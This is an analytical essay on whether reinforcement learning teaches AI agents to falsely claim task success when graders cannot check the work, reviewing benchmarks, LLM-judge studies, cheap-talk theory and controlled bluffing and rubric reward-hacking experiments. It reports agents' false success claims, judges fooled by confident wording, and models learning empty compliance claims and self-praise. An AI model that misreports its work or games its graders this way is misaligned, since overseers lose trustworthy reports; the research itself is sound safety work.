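A 2026 analysis looked for a link between how easily a task can be checked and how well agents do on it, using tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some researchers, including Greenblatt, had suggested that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. The analyst ran GPT-5.4 in each task's computer environment and had it rate the task on about 25 factors, including whether an agent could easily find out its exact score and whether the task needed a new idea.

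METR's longer tasks are usually harder for agents. To allow for this, the analyst compared the success rates of four models with the rates that METR's fitted curves predicted from each task's length. If agents do better when a task is easy to check, they should have exceeded the predicted rates on those tasks.

The analysis found almost no such effect. The analyst had named three combinations of factors in advance as the most promising. Their effects were small, with wide margins of error, and one was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other factors, only tasks that an agent could solve by combining known approaches showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and that was barely significant on one of three measures.

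The result counts against the simple view that agents do well wherever checking is easy. But it provides little evidence about hard-to-check tasks, because a program could grade every task in the set. The factors also recorded whether the agent could check its own progress while it worked, whereas the argument about overclaiming concerns whether the grader can check the result afterwards.

The analyst still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than at others. The analyst's best guess is that they do well on tasks that resemble their training and tasks where they can improve an answer in small steps. If so, agents may do better on tasks that are easy to check mainly because labs can most easily train them on tasks that a program can score.

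Software tasks can be difficult for agents even when the tasks have tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Inference code has to produce the right output quickly, and a program can usually test both the output and the speed.

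### Whether the performance gap is growing

Progress on checkable tasks has sped up. After 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying speed-up as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Readers cannot fully check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

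An estimate for well-specified tasks cannot show that the performance gap is growing, since progress on hard-to-check tasks might have sped up just as much. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so its relevance to messier work is uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately targeted these fields, where programs can easily verify answers, and Epoch warns that tasks without easy verification may not have sped up as much. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding that a program also scores. Epoch suggests that labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on that test's set-up, in which models have no external tools. This fits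 the idea that progress depends on what labs train on, not only on whether answers are easy to check.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The study of the two unpublished papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan had worked on, supports the idea of a chasm. It cannot show that the chasm is growing, because it did not track performance over time. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say they plan to repeat such evaluations regularly and expect quick near-term progress wherever success gives a verifiable signal.

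Agents also seem to be improving quickly on work that takes more judgement to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average against Epoch's rubrics. In an earlier, smaller test by Epoch's Anson Ho, AI failed every task. The tasks and scoring differed, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement from the two results. Still, they make it risky to assume that agents are improving quickly in mathematics and code but not at all on this kind of work. If agents are improving on both kinds of task, the performance gap could be growing or shrinking.

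### What people can afford to check

The verification gap is easier to show, at least for research. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days and needed experts on the question. They also spent more than 100 hours analysing the agents' logs. Few labs could examine every training attempt so closely.

The gap is probably growing. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced output that people could check in seconds. Agents now take on much longer tasks. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase in four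 years, and the speed at which experts review research has not increased as much.

But METR's horizons come from tasks that programs can grade, so the increase shows progress only on checkable work. It suggests a growing verification gap only if agents have also improved at tasks that programs cannot grade. Results from Epoch's workplace tasks suggest that they have, though nobody has tracked performance on such tasks over a comparable period.

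Rising evaluation costs also do not necessarily mean that agents' answers are getting harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over $1 million. That work would measure how long the tasks take people, which METR needs for its time horizons. A grader does not need that figure to check an agent's answer, and for some 32-hour tasks a program could check the answer in seconds.

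None of these studies measures the verification gap directly. To do that, researchers would have to follow a fixed sample of real jobs over several years, recording each year which jobs agents could do and how much effort a reliable check of each would take. Even that would not settle the premise, which is about the work developers actually give to agents. If work is hard to check, developers might respond by keeping agents on tasks with good tests. Kapoor and Narayanan note that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and more efficient, where success is easy to verify. To find out whether training is instead moving toward tasks that are harder to check, researchers would need to know what share of each lab's RL tasks lacks a reliable grader, and how that share has changed.

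## What graders go by when they cannot check the work

The argument's second premise is that graders who cannot check the work rely more on the agent's report. But graders may have other evidence, and a sensible grader might distrust a report that took the agent no effort to write.

### What a grader can see

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | What the agent claims, and any failure it admits | Whether the work happened |
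| Transcript | Which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and which errors it met | Whether its actions had the right effect in the end |
| Artefacts, such as code or a memo | Missing sections, broken code and visible mistakes | Work that the agent skipped without leaving a trace |
| Environment state, such as a database or saved settings | Whether a booking or refund exists | Whether the agent followed the right steps to make it |

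An agent's final message is weak evidence that it succeeded. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a fluent explanation does not confirm that the agent understood the request, had permission to act or changed the right thing. A web page can look correct even though the agent changed the wrong account.

Screenshots have a similar weakness. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet that displays the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed-in number. A grader has to open the file to find out which. *OpenComputer* (2026) notes that many conditions for success are part of an application's state but never appear on screen.

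A transcript shows much more, but it is full of the agent's own words. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes verifiers automatically. If the transcript and the database disagree, its verifiers go by the database, because the transcript is the evidence an agent can most easily fake. In one customer-service run, a verifier written without this rule accepted that the agent had checked the customer's identity because a date of birth came up in the conversation. The Veritas verifier rejected the run because the database had no record of an identity check.

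A grader cannot check everything from the database either. An agent may have to ask for confirmation before it issues a refund, and only the transcript can show whether it asked.

Some graders never see the agent's report. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the verifier checks only the files the agent leaves behind, so a false claim in the final message cannot affect the result. The second premise therefore concerns graders that see the agent's claims but cannot check the outcome well.

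### False success in two test suites

Advani studied LLM judges as graders of this kind. The larger of the study's two datasets contains 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final database from each run with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

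Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases that suggested a claim of completion, such as "successfully", or an admission of failure, such as "unable to process". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. The labels matched a manual check in 91.5% of 200 failures. The false-success label is fairly broad. An agent that moved a passenger to the wrong flight and truthfully reported the change would count as a false success, because the task failed and the message claimed completion.

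False claims of success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. Its reasoning often included an argument that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. These agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status. The figure excludes runs that stopped without one, and the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

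### What the judges went by

Advani gave five LLM judges 295 of the tau2-bench runs, split roughly evenly among false successes, honest failures and real successes. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was.

The study measures the judges' performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge considers a randomly chosen false success more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

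| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All the agent's prose removed | Full transcript plus the official task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

No judge scored above 0.65 under any condition, even when given checklists, told to go through the run turn by turn, or warned that agents sometimes claim to have finished when they have not.

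Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges gave higher failure scores to runs that ended by admitting failure than to runs that ended by claiming success, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But when Advani paired a failed run that admitted failure with a failed run that claimed success, the judges rated the honest run as the more likely failure in 70% to 82% of pairs. A judge that went only by the outcome would have split these pairs evenly.

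A small experiment suggests that the wording itself affects graders' verdicts. GPT-4o took runs in which an agent had failed and honestly said so, and rewrote only the closing messages so that they confidently claimed success. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

Misleading language cannot be the whole problem, though. Removing the agent's closing message raised the judges' average score only from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing all the agent's prose raised it only to 0.54. The judges were bad at working out from a log whether the task had succeeded, even when they had the official list of expected actions. They were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

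The study supports the premise that judges give weight to the report when they cannot determine the outcome. It does not show that they give it *more* weight as checking gets harder, because Advani did not compare how the same wording affected judgments of easy-to-check and hard-to-check runs.

The best judge's score of 0.54 on AppWorld is weak evidence of a second failure, though Advani treats it as one. The judges had to say whether each task was complete, but the test contained only false successes and honest failures. The right answer was always no, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

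### A classifier that counts words

Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. One counts words and pairs of words in a run's closing message, gives extra weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled examples which are associated with false success. It scored 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks outside its training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

Advani also compared the share of false successes each method would catch by flagging the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. A similar classifier caught 72% and the best judge 13%. The comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half of its test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes.

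The gap in AUROC is more meaningful, but the telecom runs explain part of it. Telecom accounted for 44% of the successful runs and hardly any of the false successes, so a classifier could reach about 0.71 just by recognising telecom conversations. When Advani trained the word-counting classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, it averaged 0.70, only a little above the best judge.

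Still, the classifiers show that the text of a run contains clues that the judges missed. The classifiers had hundreds of examples whose outcomes a program had already established, an advantage that few graders of hard-to-check work have.

### Fewer false successes where the user could look

In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the system, false success accounted for 45% and 47% of failures, respectively. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also act on the system and inspect it, false success accounted for 3%.

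This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome. A customer whose phone still doesn't work can tell the agent before it writes its closing message. That might discourage a false claim, or it might just correct an agent that wrongly believed it had succeeded.

As Advani acknowledges, one telecom domain cannot establish the cause, because it differed from the other two in many ways. Its tasks involved troubleshooting devices instead of changing orders and bookings, and agents failed half as often. The labels may also have affected the result, since several of the search phrases were about refunds, orders and reservations, and suited airlines and shops better than phone repairs. A proper test would give agents the same tasks with and without a user who can inspect the system.

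### More false success on easier tasks

In AppWorld, Advani found that false successes made up a smaller share of failures on harder tasks, contrary to the expectation that overclaiming rises with difficulty. The share was 88.2% on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that admitted failure, averaging 51 compared with 34.

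These are shares of failures, however, and agents usually fail more often on harder tasks. If, hypothetically, they failed on 10% of easy attempts and 50% of hard ones, false successes would make up about 9% of all easy attempts and 35% of all hard ones. A program also checked the outcome at every level, so the harder tasks were no harder to check. The result is evidence against a simple link between difficulty and false claims, but it is weak evidence about the effect of checkability.

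Differences between the apps may be more relevant. The share was 94.5% for Spotify and 65.2% for Amazon. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the agent has to place an order or make a payment than when it mostly has to look things up.

### If claims are free, why believe them?

A grader who knows that agents lose nothing by claiming success should expect failed agents to claim it too, and should therefore ignore the claim. If graders did this, agents would gain nothing from overclaiming, and the second premise would be false.

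This objection comes from the economic theory of cheap talk, the study of messages that senders lose nothing by sending and that prove nothing by themselves. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who has to act on the sender's message, and shows that messages can carry more information when their goals are more alike.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple model that can be applied to grading. Suppose the quality of an agent's work is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The grader wants to give a score equal to the quality, while the agent wants a score 0.1 higher. The grader cannot trust an exact figure, because the agent would exaggerate it, but the agent can credibly report whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The grader then gives the average for the reported range, which is 0.65 for work above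 0.3 and 0.15 for work below it. An agent whose work is worth exactly 0.3 wants a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Agents with worse work prefer the lower score, and agents with better work prefer the higher one. If the agent wanted a score at least 0.25 above the quality of its work, the grader could learn nothing from its reports.

An agent in RL is a more extreme case, because training rewards a higher score whatever the quality of the work. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always wants the same decision, such as a pass, its messages carry no information in any equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy). Something similar happened in AppWorld, where two of the four agent designs reported success in all 2,602 runs in which they reported anything, so their reports could not help a grader tell success from failure.

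Ignoring an agent's report is hard because the grader would have to ignore admissions of failure as well as claims of success. Even if a sceptical grader gives a claim of success only 0.5, it still scores higher than an admission given 0.2. To remove the incentive to overclaim, the grader would have to score an admitted failure as highly as a claimed success, which few graders would do.

A grader that did so, and had no other evidence, would give every attempt the same score, so the agent would learn nothing from the task. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid such a grader, even if cheap-talk theory recommends it.

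### Graders who do not adjust

Cheap-talk theory also assumes that receivers understand the sender's incentives and respond to them. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) examines what happens when some receivers do not. In its model, senders exaggerate, sophisticated receivers work out the truth by allowing for the exaggeration, and credulous receivers are fooled. If every analyst added $20 to a share-price forecast, an experienced investor could subtract the $20.

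That correction works only if agents can always exaggerate further. Kartik and colleagues note that when the scale has an upper limit, messages reveal the truth only up to some point below that limit. A report on a task has such a limit, since an agent cannot claim to have done more than the whole task. If agents that have nearly finished and agents that have finished all claim completion, even a sophisticated grader cannot tell them apart.

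An LLM judge with fixed weights and instructions resembles the credulous receiver, because it cannot learn to discount the agent's claims as the agent learns to exaggerate. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges of web agents often gave more weight to an agent's account of its progress than to visible evidence. It also found that warning the judges helped only partly and made them reject more real successes.

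People do not always adjust for overclaiming either. Kartik and colleagues cite evidence that overoptimistic recommendations from financial analysts deceive some investors, and that people in laboratory experiments differed in how shrewdly they responded to the same message. In software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when a large change has weak tests, checking it can take far more effort than accepting it. It also reports that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI do better together than either could alone, unless the explanations helped the person verify the answer. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that less experienced developers have the most trouble reviewing agents' output. This evidence concerns investors and users. Graders whom a lab has trained and paid to find faults might be harder to persuade.

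### Judges that inspect the work

Developers can have the grader check the outcome itself instead of taking the agent's work on trust. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that explores the app or computer after the agent finishes. On a set of phone tasks, it passed 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary judge model that can read images. On desktop tasks, the figures were 13.9% and 27.9%. Some of the improvement came from the exploring judge reaching no verdict in about a fifth of cases. But on the phone tasks it also recognised 88% of successful runs, compared with 70% for the ordinary judge, so it was better at telling success from failure, not just stricter.

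A verifier's design can matter more than its underlying model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a verifier that almost never passed a failed run, while two older judges did so at least 45% and 22% of the time. Giving the older judges the same model as the new verifier helped only modestly.

Verifiers that go by the outcome can also be too strict. The verifiers written by Veritas scored 0.79 for agreement with tau2-bench's official verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But on Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of solutions known to be correct. An agent trained with such a verifier would gain little from false claims, but more than half of its real successes might go unrewarded.

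Yang and colleagues tested a checker that never sees the agent's account of its work, so the account cannot influence its verdict. The checker receives only the user's instructions and access to the computer, and looks for the saved result. In one case it found only 8 of the 14 events that should have been in a calendar. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Most of these contained a wrong value or some other mistake in reasoning. The checker read the same sources as the agent, interpreted them the same way and reached the same wrong answer.

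A grader who checks the work independently may learn even less when the work is itself text the agent wrote, such as a strategy memo. If the grader sets aside every claim it cannot confirm, it may have little left to score.

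## What reinforcement learning does when false claims are paid

The argument's third premise is that reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to do whatever the grader scored highly. If so, a model should learn to make false claims when they score higher than honest answers. Researchers can test this by setting the rewards themselves. The behaviour of finished models cannot settle the question, because outsiders rarely know what those models' graders rewarded.

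In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators could not fully check the answers. The study showed that training can teach a model to mislead its graders, but not how much reward a false claim has to earn before this happens.

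### Bluffs and attempts

Bottman and Oblomkov worked out a threshold. In their main example, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample (an input on which the program fails), which the grader can check by running the program. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct", because a program can pass them and still have a bug. A grader that relies on tests will therefore reward "correct" for any buggy program whose bug the tests miss.

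On such a program, answering "correct" is a bluff and always receives a reward of b. Answering "buggy" with a counterexample is an attempt. It receives a reward of r if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p, so its average reward is pr.

Their training algorithm reinforces answers that score above the average of their group. If k of n answers are bluffs, then on average

a bluff scores (n − k)/n × (b − pr) above the group's average, and an attempt scores k/n × (pr − b) above it.

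The mix of answers affects the size of the push but not its direction. Training favours attempts when pr is larger than b and bluffs when it is smaller, so honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1.

Suppose a bluff gets a reward of 0.6, a working counterexample gets r = 0.8, and a share p = 0.66 of attempted counterexamples work. An attempt then gets pr = 0.528 on average. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the average reward is 0.564, so bluffs score 0.036 above it and training makes them more common. If the developer raises r to 1, an attempt averages 0.66 and training favours attempts instead. This is the earlier payoff inequality with q = 0, because the grader never catches a false claim, and with pr replacing h as the reward for honest work.

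Harder tasks lower p. At p = 0.66, r has to be more than about 1.5 times b, but at p = 0.2 it has to be more than five times b. A long task can easily have a success rate this low, since ten steps that each work 85% of the time will all work only about 20% of the time. A developer who keeps r at twice b would have pr/b = 1.32 on the easier task but only 0.4 on the harder one.

### When "correct" is true

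The simple rule covers only buggy programs, but a training set also contains correct ones. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training reinforces it. This also makes the model somewhat more likely to call buggy programs correct, because it gives the same answer to both.

Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this effect, κ. Each training step makes the model more honest on buggy programs when

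p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b).

Here p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards buggy programs on which the model still gives both answers. W_t and W_o measure how much the model's answers vary on buggy and correct programs respectively. A program adds 0.25 to the total if the model gives each answer half the time, and nothing if it always gives the same answer. c is what the model loses by calling a correct program buggy. The coupling s measures how far an update from a correct program moves the model's answers on buggy ones, compared with an update from another buggy program. If s is 0, the two kinds of program do not affect each other, and if s is 1, the model responds as though they were the same.

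A code model with 3 billion parameters had a measured coupling of 0.89 before RL. The model was about equally undecided about both kinds of program, and c equaled b, so κ was 0.92. Attempts therefore had to earn nearly twice as much reward as bluffs for honesty to rise from the first step.

But κ shrinks during training because the model soon becomes confident about the correct programs. A run that starts between the two thresholds should therefore become less honest at first and then recover. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the code model labeled buggy fell from 66% to 26% after ten training steps and to zero after 30. By step 100 it had risen to 39% and was still rising. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, the initial drop disappeared. The model labeled 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10, but by step 30 it also labeled every correct program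 buggy.

This effect could explain how agents come to declare tasks complete because their training tasks usually were, as Sam Marks suggests. If "done" is true on most checkable tasks, rewarding it there could make agents say it more often on hard-to-check tasks too, even if no grader rewards a false "done". But the measured couplings are between examples of one narrow task, and training on reports about software fixes may have much less effect on reports about market studies, or the reverse.

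### How well the rule held

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on three kinds of task with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Besides the code task, they used logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The bluff was to claim, without a valid proof, that the goal follows. The honest answer was that it does not, along with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check that list.

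The third task, school mathematics, reversed the roles. Saying "I don't know" always earned a reward, while giving an actual answer was risky.

A run counted as surviving if the model was still honest on at least 60% of the relevant test questions at the end, and as collapsed if it was honest on at most 20%. On the mathematics task, "honest" meant answering the question instead of falsely claiming not to know the answer.

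| Task and model | p before RL | Nearest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Nearest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs, 3B model | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs, 3B model | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
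| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, 1.5B model | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. The researchers measured p before RL and did not adjust the rule to fit the outcomes, so this is a fairly strong result. The code results are less precise, because runs at 1.25 were still recovering when training stopped. Most of the collapse and survival points in the table also come from one run each.

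The threshold also depends on whether the algorithm divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Many versions do, but the one used in these experiments did not. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would have lowered the threshold on the easier logic puzzles from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

The logic puzzles also had a simpler solution that isn't available for strategy memos. A program could check a proof of either answer, so the grader could reward only valid proofs. Models trained this way (the "extra training" in the table) stayed at least 90% honest.

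### Runs that recovered

Some runs recovered despite starting slightly below the threshold. In these, the model got better at making valid attempts while training pushed it towards bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Honesty recovers if p rises enough to bring pr/b above 1 before the model stops making attempts. If the attempts stop first, the model has nothing left to improve.

The researchers tested the explanation by comparing two rewards, a checker and a lottery. The checker gave a reward of r only for valid attempts. The lottery gave r at random, regardless of validity, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker rewarded improvement.

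On the easier logic puzzles at pr/b = 0.95, all four checker runs became much less honest and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest. All four lottery runs collapsed to 1% or less. The checker runs had raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted pr/b above 1. Across all nine matched pairs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five checker runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed.

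A model might also raise its success rate by attempting only the easy puzzles. To check for this, the researchers compared each attempt with the original model's success rate on the same puzzle. They found that choosing easier puzzles explained only about one point of a 12-point rise, and the rest was real improvement.

Before the runs on the harder puzzles at pr/b = 0.92 finished, they recorded a prediction that each checker run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checker runs recovered, although they ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at almost zero.

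If a judge of hard-to-check work cannot tell sound work from unsound, its rewards are much like the lottery's. It may give honest attempts a decent average score, but it does not teach the model to make better ones. Most judges can tell some difference, so they fall somewhere between the lottery and the checker.

### Paying too much for honesty

A developer might respond by making r very large, but a large reward for finding bugs can push the model to call correct programs buggy. This works against the push from training on correct programs, which leads the model to call buggy ones correct. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that on the code task, the push to call programs buggy would outweigh the other when pr/b is above about 2.2.

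To test this, they trained both code models at 2 and at 3. At 2, the models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs as correct, about as many as before RL. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Calling a correct program buggy never earned a reward, because no counterexample could work on it. The models did so because of what they had learned on buggy programs.

The researchers compare this with work by Cheng and colleagues, who used RL to train a model to stop agreeing with false statements. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

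On the mathematics task, a heavy penalty for wrong answers had a similar effect. The model started out 70% accurate and could avoid the penalty by saying "I don't know". When a wrong answer lost about 9.4 points, the trained model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training. With a penalty of about 2.9 points, it still answered 94% of problems.

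*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes exams in which a wrong answer loses nine points when the confidence level is 0.9, and the larger penalty is close to that. A model that knew exactly which answers were right would have kept giving those, but this one gave up on nearly everything. Heavy penalties for overclaiming could likewise produce agents that report failure after succeeding, if they cannot tell which of their attempts worked.

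### Starting generously

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest a schedule called "generous, then cut". The developer first rewards valid attempts generously, so that the model improves and becomes sure about the other kind of question. Once the success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the intended r/b, the developer lowers r/b to that level.

On the easier logic puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3.0, then cut r so that pr/b would have been 0.95 for the original model. Because p had risen to 0.87, pr/b was actually 1.06 after the cut. The model stayed at least 89% honest for another 100 steps. Models trained with the lower r from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

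The schedule mattered more on the harder puzzles. After 200 steps that rewarded only valid proofs, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three later runs and ended between 78% and 82%. Models that began with the lower reward ended between 20% and 47%.

The check during the generous phase also helped. When the researchers used the lottery for that phase, p did not improve. After the same cut, the model's honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

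These results come from only one model trained with generous rewards at each level of difficulty, so they do not show how reliable the reward schedule is. The schedule also requires a verifier that can recognise good attempts. A developer without one can generously reward reports that admit problems, but may not be able to tell whether the agent is getting better at finding problems.

### What a collapsed model still represents

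A model that always bluffs might have lost the ability to tell true answers from false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They fitted the probe on the easier logic puzzles before RL, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

Given one randomly chosen puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models were therefore giving false answers even though their internal activity still distinguished true from false.

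With its original cutoff, however, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which the models bluffed, because training had shifted its scores. To set a new cutoff, a developer would need some puzzles with known answers, and known answers are scarce when work is hard to check. The result does not show that the models intended to deceive anyone.

### Claims of compliance in rubric training

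Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unsupported claims. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a model learned to make such claims when its reward came from an ordinary LLM judge, which scored answers to science questions against a rubric.

Before RL, the researchers prepared the models in one of two ways. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning, in which the smaller model learned to reproduce answers written by a larger model that was given the rubric. The alternative was on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model wrote its own answers. At each word or part of a word, it learned to match the probabilities that the larger model, also given the rubric, assigned to possible continuations.

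During RL, the baseline model increasingly described its answers as correct or compliant instead of supplying what the question asked for. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for the model prepared by distillation.

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The baseline model did not give the derivation, but stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, that its argument was factual and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge awarded it full marks. The other model gave formulas and scored 0.648.

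The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged responses, giving no credit for such claims alone and quoting supporting text. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The regrading shows that much of the baseline's score had depended on such claims, although telltale phrases do not prove that an answer is empty.

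The model prepared by distillation scored higher than the baseline even under the original judge, before regrading, so making false claims was not the best way to earn a high score. The baseline learned to make them, and they scored well enough for the habit to persist. In 41.2% of its groups at step 600, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric score did not reward a real derivation more than a claim of having written one.

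Changing the larger model's instructions did not remove the problem. In the first experiment, the researchers had told it to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. In a second, they asked only for a complete answer, and the baseline model learned to write outlines instead. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide an explanation and a numerical example, gave neither itself, and received full marks. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

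Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that distillation helped because the model never learned to copy whole answers written with access to the rubric. Those answers may have contained claims that they met the rubric, alongside real content. A model that had learned to make such claims would give the judge more chances to reward them during RL than a model that rarely made them.

The researchers did not test this explanation directly. They could have done so by removing every claim of compliance from the larger model's answers and repeating the baseline.

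RL also improved the baseline's answers. On separate test questions, graded by a different judge that gave no credit for empty claims, RL raised the 3-billion-parameter baseline's score from 0.606 to 0.682. The distilled model scored 0.735. The same RL run can therefore teach a model real skills and teach it to make false claims, and a rising score does not show how much of each it has learned.

### A bonus for self-praise

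A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that the judge's rewards cause this behaviour. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, scored each answer with an ordinary judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in it. In some runs that feature was explicit self-praise. They recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to optimise for the bonus.

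Their 4-billion-parameter model learned to praise itself on both sets of tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it trained without the bonus but fell to 36.1 with it. Self-praise is not always an overclaim, since it can be deserved, but the experiment shows that training with a judge that favors self-praise can make a model worse at the task.

The habit of self-praise appeared late, around step 460 on the medical questions and step 478 on the instruction-following tasks. Lack of ability does not explain the delay, because the model could already praise itself on request 95% of the time. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that models exploited a feature sooner when it already tended to appear in good answers. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers. By contrast, a bonus for certain words that were slightly more common in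 good answers took effect by step 116 on the instruction-following tasks.

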